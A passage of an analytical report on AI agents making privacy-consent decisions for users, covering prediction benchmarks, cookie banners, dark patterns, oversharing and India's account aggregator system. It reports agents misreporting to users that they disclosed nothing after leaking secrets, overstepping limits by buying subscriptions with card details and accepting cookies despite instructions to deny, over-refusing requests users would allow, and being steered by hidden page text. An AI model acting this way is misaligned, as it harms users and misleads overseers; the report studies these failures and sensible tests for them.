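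Newer models still have this difficulty. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, one of them by Wu and colleagues. The models received information about each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and often demographic details, but none of the person's past decisions. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time.

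That figure is lower partly because the test was harder. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent on them. Predicting "sometimes" for someone who answered "often" also counted as an error. The models were probably limited more by a lack of information about the person than by their reasoning ability, since larger models and longer reasoning brought almost no improvement. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who worry about their data frequently share it anyway.

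*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of simulated users reproduce published findings about real users. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests drawn from 15 human studies and scores how closely the simulated results match the originals, from 0 to 100. Twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64, and newer and larger models did not reliably score higher. The scores compare results for whole populations, so a score of 64 does not mean that a model predicted 64 per cent of individual choices.

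The benchmark is more useful for showing that simulated users can follow a blanket rule where real people respond to circumstances. In one of the original experiments, people disclosed more when a website displayed a link to its privacy policy. Among simulated users given descriptions of their general attitudes to privacy and security, at least 99 out of 100 gave false details with or without the link. A note in an agent's memory that its user "cares about privacy" could similarly lead the agent to refuse requests the user would have accepted.

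*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by turning a person's earlier decisions into a written description of that person. The prompt tells the model to follow the description's logic "even if you personally disagree with it". This guards against the model projecting its own views onto the user, as human surrogates have been found to do.

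### Accuracy and the share of requests answered

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often have to choose between tedious manual approval and leaving the decisions to a language model. As a compromise, a system that estimates its own confidence can answer when confidence is high and ask the user otherwise. Raising the confidence threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more requests for the user.

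Wu and colleagues' best-known figure, 94.4 per cent accuracy, covers only predictions above a confidence threshold. At that threshold, the predictor answered 25.9 per cent of the requests and left the rest to the user. The answered requests were also the easy ones. If nearly everybody grants most of them, a predictor that always said yes would also have scored well on them.

Groschupp and colleagues set separate thresholds for granting and refusing, because a wrong grant may do more harm than a wrong refusal. They had GPT-4o refuse whenever refusal seemed more likely than not, but grant only when its confidence reached 100 per cent. It answered 64.3 per cent of the requests and made no wrong grants, but 30 per cent of its answers were wrong refusals.

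The model made no wrong grants under the stricter threshold because it granted hardly anything. Its published error rates without that threshold imply that it refused about 64 per cent of all requests. With the threshold, it answered almost exactly the same share, so nearly all of its answers must have been refusals, and it must have left to the user nearly all the requests it would otherwise have granted. Such an agent would spare its user some pop-ups, but she would still have to approve almost everything she wanted to allow.

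*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIEL, a system that uses logical rules to decide which requests for a user's data to answer. A language model ranks kinds of data by how sensitive the user seems to find them, recipients by how much she trusts them, and purposes by how relevant and well protected they are. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one respect. If the user once gave a bank her full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that she would give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose. If she refused to give a hospital part of the number, ARIEL infers that she would also refuse to give it the whole number. Each precedent counts as one vote, and the agent asks her when there are no precedents or the votes are tied.

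The researchers tested ARIEL on older surveys about smart-home assistants and student records, using 60 of each person's answers to predict ten others. ARIEL, using GPT-5 as its language model, answered 76 per cent of the smart-home requests and 53 per cent of the student ones. The paper's headline result is a 40.6 per cent cut in error on requests that users would approve, measured by F1, a score lowered by both missed and mistaken approvals. But in that comparison, ARIEL answered about half of the student requests, while GPT-5 alone answered 98 per cent.

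On the student requests that ARIEL answered, GPT-5 was right about 86 per cent of the time when the researchers simply showed it the same past decisions, compared with 87 per cent for ARIEL. The rules add little to the accuracy of the answers, but they work well for identifying which requests past decisions can settle. On the student requests that ARIEL left to the user, GPT-5 was right only about 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers let it answer "undetermined", it did so for only 59 of the 3,020 requests. ARIEL can also show which earlier decision led to each answer, so an auditor has something to check.

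The table compares these results. The accuracy figures for smart-home and student requests are derived from the published F1 scores. A dash means the most common answer is unknown for the requests the system chose to answer.

| Requests | Evidence about the user | Share answered | Accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | Profile only | 100% | 66.9% | 69.3% |
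| Agent permissions | Profile and past decisions | 100% | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| Agent permissions | The same, high confidence only | 25.9% | 94.4% | – |
| Phone permissions (GPT-4o) | None | 100% | 66.5% | 56% |
| Phone permissions (GPT-4o) | Privacy statement | 100% | 70.4% | 56% |
| Smart home (GPT-5) | 60 past decisions | 100% | 87% | 65% |
| Smart home (ARIEL) | 60 past decisions | 76% | 92% | – |
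| Student records (GPT-5) | 60 past decisions | 100% | 79% | 54% |
| Student records (ARIEL) | 60 past decisions | 53% | 87% | – |

### When the user's first answer is wrong

In all of these scores, the user's own answer counts as the correct one. Groschupp and colleagues tested this assumption by showing participants some of the decisions that GPT-4o had made from their privacy statements, with its reasons, and asking whether they agreed. In the 611 cases where the model and the participant had disagreed about whether to grant access, participants preferred the model's choice on review in 49 per cent, rejected it in 42 per cent and were unsure about the rest. Many of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been mistakes by the user, and a predictor with a perfect score would have repeated any such mistakes.

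When users make mistakes, they tend to grant too much access. In six of the phone scenarios, an app asked for access that brought no apparent benefit or was unrelated to what the user was doing, and participants still granted 45 per cent of these requests. Wu and colleagues likewise included data that the task did not require. Participants who believed the data was necessary shared it about 78 per cent of the time, and even those who recognised that it was unnecessary shared it 38 per cent of the time. An agent that learns from such answers will also come to share too much, and its accuracy score will rise as it does so.

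"Too much" here means more than the researchers thought the task needed, and users may disagree. Participants often shared the name of their online workspace when the task didn't call for it. Some were probably confused, but others may not have minded, in which case sharing it was no mistake by their own standards. A list of necessary data is therefore useful for finding answers to check, but not for determining what the user wanted.

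Participants' revised answers may reflect persuasion, because they read the model's reasons before answering again and nobody presented the case for their original choice. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's decision was correct or its explanation was merely persuasive. When participants had allowed access and the model refused it, they switched to the model's answer 60 per cent of the time, but when they had refused and the model allowed it, they switched only 27 per cent of the time. This suggests that persuasion does not explain all the changes, since it should have worked about equally well in both directions. Some participants probably did regret allowing so much access, although a long survey about sharing data may also have made them more cautious.

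The paper's estimate that the model succeeded in 79 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of request, also mixes prediction with persuasion, as with the resuscitation agent that Sim and colleagues tested. For requests without a scenario, the model initially agreed with participants 71 per cent of the time. The researchers raised this score to 87 per cent by adding cases in which participants first disagreed with the model but later accepted its view. Only the lower figure applies to an agent that silently answers consent requests, because it gives its user no reasons to change their mind.

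People are also inconsistent without any prompting. Groschupp and colleagues asked some participants which permissions they had granted on their own phones. The participants had faced the same choice in the study for 472 of those permissions, and had granted only 77 per cent of them there. One person in the smart-home survey objected to sharing bank details for making transactions but accepted sharing them for no stated purpose. Such contradictions limit how accurately any agent can predict a user's choices.

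A better test would score agents only on answers that users stand by. Researchers could repeat the requests some days later, either without the model's reasons or with reasons for and against, and exclude any answers that changed. This would leave fewer usable answers, but it would no longer reward an agent for imitating a hurried tap on "Allow".

### Sharing through an agent

Predicting from past choices also assumes that a user wants her agent to share whatever she would share herself. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) tested this with 169 Americans and 60 scenarios in which someone passes on private information in a message or post. Each scenario had nine versions, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. Some participants judged whether they would be comfortable with a human sending each version, and others judged whether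 they would be comfortable with an AI agent sending it automatically.

Overall, participants did not accept sharing significantly less often when an agent did it, but they were warier of messages that identified someone. People sharing their own information accepted fully identifying messages about 24 percentage points less often when the agent would send them. This drop was statistically significant for general and moderately detailed messages, but not for the most detailed ones.

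Booking forms ask for this kind of information, such as names and passport numbers. A woman who has typed her passport number into a dozen websites may not want her agent to hand it over unasked, so her history could overstate what the agent may share. But the evidence is indirect. The 24-point drop comes from an exploratory analysis that compared different groups of people, and the scenarios were social messages that broke ordinary privacy norms, whereas someone who sends an agent to buy a plane ticket knows that the airline needs her name. Flemings, Yi and colleagues recognise that the gap could affect ARIEL too, since the surveys they used did not ask about agents acting for the participants.

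Guo and colleagues also found that people's choices in one situation poorly predicted their choices in another. The same person's judgements in two different scenarios matched 64 per cent of the time, while two different people judging the same scenario under the same conditions matched 59 per cent of the time. A user's choice in another scenario was therefore only slightly more informative than a stranger's choice in the same one. Wu and colleagues found much more consistency, probably because they asked about routine tasks instead of disclosures that most people would consider inappropriate. Past choices are therefore likely to be a good guide for routine tasks such as restaurant bookings, but a poor one for a first request for medical records.

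### Comparison with surrogates

Wu and colleagues' 85 per cent accuracy looks far better than surrogates' 68 per cent, and part of the advantage is real. The predictor's kappa, or agreement beyond chance, works out at about 0.67, well above any surrogate result in the stroke study. The predictor was given dozens of the user's own answers to similar questions, which a husband deciding about his wife's resuscitation never has. An agent that handles its user's requests every day could build up the same kind of record.

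The study's design also explains part of the advantage. Participants answered everything in one sitting of about 18 minutes, so the model had to predict what someone would answer moments later rather than a year later. The researchers also excluded requests that participants wanted to keep deciding themselves. Surrogates, by contrast, had to predict what patients would want in conditions most of them had never experienced.

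Surrogates are best compared with an agent that knows its user in general but has not seen her decide, and the two perform similarly. GPT-4o with a privacy statement was right about 70 per cent of the time, much like surrogates and the Swiss model that predicted people's wishes about resuscitation. Even this comparison is loose, because always giving the most common answer would have scored higher on the Swiss question than on the phone permissions.

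An agent's errors also add up, as a surrogate's rarely do. At the error rates Wu and colleagues measured, an agent answering a similar mix of 20 requests a day would wrongly refuse about two and wrongly grant about one. The user would probably notice the refusals, because something she wanted would not happen, but she might never find out about the wrong grants.

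## Where agents go wrong when they meet a consent request

An agent can correctly predict that its user would refuse a request and grant it anyway. Accuracy tests miss this failure because they only require a model to state a decision. On a real website, the agent has to deal with the request before it can finish its task, and the site's designer usually wants it to consent. A better standard fixes only the failures that happen because the agent's goal is unclear. The others require better software or different incentives for the companies that supply it.

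### Accepting in order to continue

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian news site and asked three models to summarise its main article. They tested each model ten times on each of three cookie banners. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies every time, both when the banner blocked the page and when it was a strip at the bottom that they could have ignored. GPT-4o never accepted on the strip but accepted in eight of ten trials with the blocking banner. Refusing required opening a settings panel to reach the "deny all" button, which no model ever did.

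Agents sometimes accept even when refusing is just as easy. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial agents on a cookie banner with accept and reject buttons side by side. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that operates a whole desktop, rejected cookies when the banner left the page readable, closed the banner when it covered the text, and accepted cookies when it had to answer before it could see the page. Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one setting. Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner and asked how to proceed.

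An overseer can test for these reversals by showing the agent the same consent request twice, once blocking the page and once not. The user's wishes are the same both times, so if the answer changes, the agent is answering to get the request out of its way.

*Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which ran 24,120 trials on mock websites with blocking banners, using six models from 2024 and 2025. Without any instruction about privacy, agents accepted in 84.5 per cent of the trials in which they made an explicit choice. When the prompt said "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", they still accepted in 14.4 per cent. With that instruction, the rate ranged from 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 46.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and it also depended on the banner.

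| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Pre-checked boxes | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |

The result for manipulative wording contradicts the 2025 experiment, in which an openly manipulative banner deterred all three models. That banner warned that an "offer" was about to expire and claimed that 97.3 per cent of users chose "full activation", so the models may have taken it for an advertisement. Since the two results conflict, crude manipulation can't be counted on to make an agent careful.

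The 84.5 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people who answer cookie banners accept about as often. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reports a 2023 study of real visitors, in which 68 per cent ignored or closed the banner, 25.4 per cent accepted everything, 5.3 per cent rejected everything and 0.4 per cent opened the detailed settings. Among those who pressed accept or reject, about 83 per cent accepted. The paper also cites a survey in which 33 per cent of people said they customise their choices, though hardly any visitors in the 2023 study did. The 14.4 per cent figure is more serious, because in those cases the agent had the user's written instruction to refuse.

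A clear rule therefore prevents most cases of this failure, and better engineering has to prevent the rest. Perplexity's Comet browser blocks cookie banners before they load, so its agent never has to answer them. Ordinary code could also press "reject" wherever that button exists, without calling the model. If there is no such button, the agent should stop and ask the user.

Agents will also spend money to get past an obstacle. Nitu and colleagues gave the models fake card details and told them to enter any sweepstake they found on the news site, where entry required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought one in all ten trials and Gemini in seven, though none of them had subscribed just to read a paywalled article. They seem to have treated the purchase as authorised because the task depended on it. A spending limit would have stopped them, as would a rule against inferring permission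 for a new payment from the task.

### Interfaces built to steer

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people into choices they did not intend. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such designs in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. They used TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites: a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site. They could switch each of 14 dark patterns on or off. One was a cookie pop-up with a bright "accept all" button and a refusal option hidden behind several clicks. Another slipped a warranty into the shopping basket.

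Researchers ran six GPT-4o agents three times through each of 88 scenarios, each containing one dark pattern. The agents fell for the dark patterns 41 per cent of the time on average, and those best at finishing tasks fell for them most often. Skyvern's rate was 72 per cent and Agent-E's was 12 per cent. When the researchers watched recordings of weaker agents that had failed the task and avoided the dark pattern, they found that most had got stuck or given up before it could work, so Agent-E's low rate is not evidence of caution.

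People resist dark patterns better than agents do. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), dark patterns succeeded against agents in 60 to 79 per cent of 600 generated tasks, depending on the agent, and against human participants in 31 per cent. With the dark patterns removed, the agents completed nearly every task and never made the unwanted choice, so the design caused the failures. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

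Newer models seem to have reversed that trend. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping tasks in which the user's request determines exactly one best product. Across five model families, agents bought that product in 78.6 per cent of runs on neutral marketplaces and in 17.3 per cent when the same marketplaces used sponsored placement, late fees, scarcity warnings and similar devices. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these devices far better than older models, and on one marketplace that used them, its score rose from 51.7 per cent with little reasoning to 90 per cent with more. *CAVEAT*'s results differ from TrickyArena's partly because *CAVEAT* counts an agent that gets stuck as a failure, while TrickyArena counts it as having escaped the trap.

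Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in a steered shop with 2,112 products. It stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable. The experiment tested purchases, but an agent that settles for the first acceptable product may well click the first button that lets it continue. That would explain why no model in the 2025 banner test opened the settings.

A better standard would help little here, because the shopping requests already stated what the user wanted, except when a request gave two preferences equal weight. The agent then usually bought the product it had seen that was best on the preference mentioned first. A user who asks for a booking that is "quick and private" might likewise get the quickest one regardless of privacy, and a rule that ranks the two would prevent that. Most of the improvement came from software that made the agent write down the user's objective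 before browsing and check its decision before paying. In the large shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from zero to 80 per cent. Warnings were much less effective. In a small test by Ersoy and colleagues, agents given specific instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern still fell for it 43 per cent of the time.

An overseer can detect steering by changing how a request is presented, keeping its terms the same, and checking whether the agent's answer changes. The overseer needs a copy of the page's code as well as screenshots, because a website can show an agent text that its user will never see. In the news-site experiment, the agents ignored advertisements that consisted only of a linked image, but clicked them in 29 of 30 trials after the researchers added an off-screen description.

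### Sharing more than the task needs

An agent can also give data away when nobody has asked for it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, tested agents shopping on Amazon and eBay in 1,080 runs. Each agent received background about an invented user, only some of it relevant. To buy glucose test strips, for example, the agent needs to know about the user's diabetes but not about her divorce. It can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product labelled "Divorce Party".

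On Amazon, GPT-4o running in a framework called Browser-Use openly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and similar actions, and 182 times through typed text. The paper's headline claim that agents overshare five times more through actions than through text comes from these counts. On eBay, the same software made 28 disclosures through actions and 58 through text, so the ratio depends heavily on the site. The counts include trivial facts, such as a preference for Bluetooth, as well as sensitive ones.

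*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to look up her role in her trade union, and later to register her for a community event. She has told it not to tell any website about her accounts or personal details. The event site lets people register through one of several organisations, including her union, or without naming any. Agents that had read about her union role registered her through the union in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

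Across 20 such scenarios, agents picked the option that matched the user's secret in 61.1 per cent of sessions. They picked options that matched a different secret only 1.2 per cent of the time, so they were not simply favouring certain buttons. Agents revealed the secret in 56.7 per cent of the 1,383 sessions in which they had noted beforehand that they would not share what they had learned.

The agents may have gone wrong partly because they did not regard a click as a disclosure. After opening a help page for Premium subscribers, Claude told the user that it had only used her plan "internally to pick the correct guide". The instruction covered what agents tell websites but did not mention clicks, so a more explicit rule might help. Agents were far more careful about revealing the user's bank or health provider, and usually typed in her details instead of linking the account.

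Rules against oversharing can also fail. In a small test with 13 invented users, Roh and colleagues told an agent not to use irrelevant information, and its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86 per cent, perhaps because the warning drew attention to that information. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better, since an agent cannot reveal facts it does not have. It also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points.

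When an agent overshares, no consent request appears in the log, and the agent's own account of what it did is unreliable. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions in which agents leaked the secret, they told the user that they had disclosed nothing. To detect oversharing, an overseer can plant a made-up fact in the agent's background information and then check the website's record of clicks and searches for signs of it.

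### When the provider gains from sharing

An agent's provider also receives data. Seven of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues examined work only with models on remote servers, so the pages they read leave the user's device. Suppose an agent opens its user's bank statement, decides that a lender should not see it, and refuses the lender's request. The provider may already have received the statement's contents, but a log of consent decisions would record only the refusal.

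Some providers of browser assistants share such data or build profiles from it. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited assistants that run as browser extensions in *Big Help or Big Brother?*. According to UC Davis, where the lead researchers work, these assistants collect and share sensitive data without users' knowledge. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* reports that two of them, Sider and TinaMind, sent users' prompts and identifying information such as IP addresses to Google Analytics. Others profiled users by age, gender, income and interests based on their activity.

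The audit rated Perplexity's assistant the most private. But in September 2025 Brave recorded a different Perplexity product, the Comet browser, copying a user's conversation history into other companies' search boxes. Brave has its own interest here, since it is developing an agent for its browser. Its employees also helped write both *SPILLage* and the study of eight agents.

This evidence shows that providers have a motive and an opportunity, but not that either has made an agent more willing to accept consent requests. Showing that would require comparing the agent's answers with and without the reward, as in the test for the lender's fee. The conflict exists under every standard, so the remedies have to change what the provider receives or earns. Examples include running the model on the user's device, barring the provider from reusing what the agent reads, and prohibiting payments from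 the companies that ask for data. An overseer can check for hidden collection by recording the agent's network traffic, which shows where the data went regardless of what the agent decided.

### Withdrawal that stops at the first recipient

Suppose an agent lets a hotel share its user's address with the hotel's partners, and the user withdraws consent a week later. By then the hotel has passed the address to a tour company, whose booking agent has sent it to a driver. The hotel may honour the withdrawal while the tour company and the driver keep the address. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the hotel erases the data, it must tell the recipients it has done so, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

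*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) cites research that tracked opt-out requests from submission to outcome and found that a substantial portion failed, stayed ambiguous or required excessive extra steps. Saito and colleagues point out that websites typically bury the option to reverse a cookie choice in their settings, while an agent moves on with its task as soon as it accepts.

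There is less evidence about longer chains. Experts at a workshop described by Jenkins and colleagues expect a single instruction to set off many dependent actions by different agents and tools, each harder to trace than the last. The records needed to follow the data may belong to another company, and it may be unclear who can revoke an approval. These are informed expectations, since nobody at the workshop measured how often withdrawing consent fails.

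The effects of a user's consent can persist in the agent itself. Four of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested kept cookies or other browsing data between sessions, and one of them, Director, neither told users about the data nor let them delete it. Agents also keep facts in their working notes, and withdrawing consent from a website does not remove those facts. In *AgentTell*, once an agent had written the user's secret into its memory, it gave the secret away on the next website more than 80 per cent of the time.

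No standard for deciding can fix this, because the agent is already right to withdraw consent and the difficulty is carrying out the withdrawal. The agent's record of consents has to name everyone who received the data, and the recipients need a duty to pass the withdrawal on. A standard for deciding can only reduce the damage beforehand, by making the agent more reluctant to permit onward sharing. An overseer can test whether a withdrawal worked by giving each recipient a different email address for the user. If a tour company writes to the address given to the hotel, the hotel passed it on. If the tour company keeps writing after the withdrawal, the withdrawal went no further than the hotel.

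### One mistake across millions of users

Agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake, whereas relatives who misjudge patients' wishes make different mistakes in different families. Suppose a million users would refuse a certain request, and on average their agents wrongly accept it 5 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, about 50,000 users would be affected, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. If all the agents behaved identically, the whole million would be affected in one case out of twenty, and nobody would be affected in the rest. The average is the same, but when agents behave identically, a website that finds wording they wrongly accept can use it on every user.

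Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In the 2025 banner test, two of the models accepted the ordinary banners in all 40 trials, which is nearly identical behaviour. Using a different model would not always help, since all six models leaked the secret in 14 of the 20 *AgentTell* scenarios. The surrounding software also matters. In the TrickyArena tests, GPT-4o had the highest rate of falling for dark patterns when it ran inside Skyvern and the lowest inside Agent-E.

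Sometimes the shared mistake comes from software bundled with the agent rather than from the model. Ukani and colleagues found that one version of Browser Use accepted cookies on all three of their test pages because it came with an extension, "I still don't care about cookies", that removes banners by accepting them. Everyone who ran that version with its default settings would have got the same result, whatever they had told the agent about privacy.

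A shared standard can cause correlated errors too. If a provider tells its agents to accept whatever most people accept, every user in the minority gets the wrong answer at once. Rules and predictions specific to each user would spread those errors out, so a better standard would partly fix this problem. It would not help when the same flaw in a model or its software overrides everyone's rules. Providers can limit that risk by testing each update against known banner designs and releasing it to a few users first. They can also correct a shared error for everyone in one update, whereas nobody can correct the mistakes of a million families at once.

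In a single user's log, an unwanted acceptance looks like an ordinary mistake. The problem becomes visible only when someone pools many users' records and sees acceptances jump at one website or on the day a new model version comes out. Usually only the provider has those records.

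## Testing the standards in India's account aggregator system

India's account aggregator system keeps far better records of consent to share financial data than an AI agent's log does. An account aggregator is a company licensed by the central bank to pass financial data between institutions with the customer's consent. An Indian lender can use one to request a customer's bank transactions, for example. Each approval produces a consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of what data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long. This artefact should be among the consent records most likely to show whether an agent followed its user's instructions, predicted her choice or served her interests.

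Indian lenders used to ask borrowers for PDF bank statements, which people can alter, or for their online banking passwords (Business Standard, *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1*, 2026). Aggregators have replaced much of this. By June 2026, customers had given more than 450 million consents and were giving over 700,000 a day (IANS, *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26*, 2026). On 1 December, IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026) reported totals of 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data transfers. With about eleven transfers per consent, one wrong grant can release data many times.

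The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, first issued rules for aggregators in 2016. The current version is the *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies - Account Aggregator) Directions, 2025*, issued that November. RBI (2025) described the draft as consolidating the existing instructions on an "as-is" basis.

The directions forbid an aggregator to retrieve, share or transfer any financial information without the customer's explicit consent. The aggregator may not keep the information, use it for anything else, or ask for customers' bank passwords and PINs. It must let customers withdraw consent for all or part of the information. The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026) explains that the aggregator cannot read the data it transfers because they are encrypted.

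### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the borrower with the car loan lives in India and her loan starts on 1 January 2027. She signs up with an aggregator using her mobile number. To link her bank account, the aggregator asks the bank which accounts match her details, the bank replies with masked account numbers, and she confirms the right one, for instance by entering a code from the bank.

The lender then sends the aggregator a consent request, but cannot collect the consent itself. ReBIT, the RBI's technology subsidiary, wrote the network's technical standard, *NBFC - Account Aggregator (AA) API Specification* (2023), which requires that linking accounts and managing consent "happen directly between the Customer and the AA". The borrower reads the request in the aggregator's app, selects the accounts it will cover, and approves it. The aggregator creates the artefact, signs it digitally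 and sends it to the bank.

To collect the data, the lender gives the aggregator the artefact's identification number, and the aggregator forwards the request to the bank. The bank checks that the artefact is valid, that the dates and use match its terms, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the data and sends them through the aggregator to the lender. The lender can repeat this every month without the borrower doing anything.

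The *FAQ* from Sahamati, the network's self-regulatory organisation, explains that the bank verifies the aggregator and its signature, and trusts the aggregator to have authenticated the customer. The bank never asks the borrower whether she agreed, so all the later checks depend on a single on-screen approval. If an AI agent gave that approval, the bank's checks would not reveal it.

### The lender's request as an artefact

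The table fills in the main terms for the borrower's loan. The RBI's directions require some of them, such as the purpose, the recipient and the expiry date, and the technical standards supply the rest.

| Term | The lender's request |
|---|---|
| Customer | The borrower, by her identifier with the aggregator |
| Recipient | The lender |
| Purpose | Assessing the loan and monitoring it until she repays it |
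| Data types | Bank deposits, including individual transactions |
| Date range of the data | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2030 |
| Frequency | Once a month |
| Data life (how long the lender may process the data) | Until 31 December 2030 |
| Start and expiry of the consent | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030 |
| Signature | The aggregator's |

The date range begins a year before the loan because the lender wants twelve months of past transactions. It ends four years after the loan starts because Sahamati's *AA Uniform Code of Conduct* (2022) requires the range to include data the lender will collect in the future. A borrower who glances at the screen might not realise that a "date range" can cover purchases she has not made yet.

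Data life is even easier to misread. Sahamati's code defines it as the period in which the lender may process the data. Storage is separate, depends on the lender's other legal obligations, and can last much longer, so an agent would misinform the borrower if it told her that her lender would delete everything at the end of 2030. She may not see the term at all, because ReBIT's *NBFC-AA Client Standards Adoption Confirmation Report*, a checklist for companies in the network, leaves data life off its list of terms for the main consent screen and lets the app show the remaining terms under "View More".

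The four-year expiry is longer than Sahamati recommends. A guideline still under discussion when Sahamati published the code advises limiting consent to one or two years, with the option to extend it, because customers may forget that they gave it. With a two-year limit, the borrower's lender would have to ask her again halfway through the loan. But if an agent renewed such consents for her automatically, she could forget them as easily as a four-year consent.

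The most useful answer the borrower could have given her agent is that lenders may see a year of statements once but may never have continuing access. She cannot give that answer either, because Sahamati's code only lets a customer approve or reject the lender's terms. If she rejects them, the lender is expected to send a corrected request, and any negotiation happens outside the aggregator's app. She can choose which accounts to include, so she could leave out the one she uses for medical bills.

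A finer choice of which data to share would protect her better. ReBIT's specification divides account data into a profile of the owner, a summary that includes the account's value, and the transactions themselves. A lender that asked only for the summary would not learn which doctors she pays. The specification also provided for filters on the data, but according to Sahamati's code, the network had not implemented them by August 2022. An agent could help by asking the lender for narrower terms before the request reaches her.

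### What the artefact can test

An auditor can use the artefact to check whether a transfer stayed within its permitted scope. If the lender asked for data twice in one month, or after the consent had expired, the bank should refuse, and its log of requests would record the attempt. This protects users much better than a cookie banner does, because with a banner the website that wants the data also applies the user's choice. However, the bank's checks end when the data reach the lender. The RBI's directions forbid the lender to use the data for any purpose the artefact does not specify, but an auditor cannot detect such use from the artefact.

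The consent artefact also gives little indication of why anyone approved the request. Three borrowers might have the same lender and loan terms. One reads the request and approves it herself. Another has set a rule that lenders may have continuing access, and her agent applies it. The third has never considered the question, and her agent guesses that she would agree. Their artefacts could be identical except for the customers' details.

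Following instructions is the easiest of the three standards to audit here. The borrower could set a rule that no lender may have continuing access to her accounts, and an agent could apply it by rejecting any request where the recipient is a lender and the frequency is more than once. An auditor could run the same test over thousands of artefacts. An auditor could not test her remark about keeping her spending private this way, because it does not correspond to any term in the artefact. Even for a precise rule, the auditor needs a dated copy of the rule as it stood when the agent applied it, which the artefact does not contain.

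Substituted judgment requires evidence of what the borrower would have chosen, and her past consent artefacts provide less of it than one might expect from their number. They do not record what she received in return. A discount of two percentage points might have persuaded her to share her transactions with one lender, but a predictor given only the artefact could not determine whether she wanted the discount or simply did not mind being watched. The artefacts also cover different purposes. IANS reported in June that nearly 60 million people use the network for apps that help them manage their money. Such an app needs regular updates to work, so approving one is weak evidence of whether a customer would let a lender watch her account for four years.

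Her record probably also contains too few refusals. The RBI's directions entitle her to a record of the consents she has given and the institutions that received her data, but do not mention requests she rejected. A predictor trained only on approvals would have no examples of her saying no. ReBIT's checklist calls for a tamper-proof audit trail of consent activities, which may include rejections. A developer who wants to predict refusals should make sure the trail records them.

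The best interests standard fares worst. Whether sharing her data is good for the borrower depends partly on the $460 saving and the 11 per cent rate she would pay if she refused, but the artefact contains neither figure. An aggregator is especially badly placed to judge her interests because it cannot read her transactions, and so cannot know that they reveal her church or her doctors. Her own agent could detect this, but only if she let it, and possibly its provider, read her statements.

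The network does protect customers' interests in a general way, by limiting what lenders should ask for. Sahamati publishes "fair use" templates that limit the date range, frequency and validity of consent for different purposes. The template for opening a derivatives trading account, for example, relies on a securities regulator's circular under which brokers may ask for six months of bank statements. An auditor can compare a request with the relevant template without knowing anything about the customer. This works well for catching excessive requests, but a request can fit the template and still be one that a particular borrower would refuse, or would be foolish to accept.

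### Where an AI agent could enter

The safest role for the borrower's agent is to advise her before she reaches the approval screen. It could explain the lender's terms, point out that the date range extends to 2030, and recommend an answer. The RBI's directions do not prevent a customer from taking advice, and ReBIT's checklist includes an optional feature that reads the consent terms aloud. The borrower would still approve or reject the request herself, so the agent would not need authority to consent for her.

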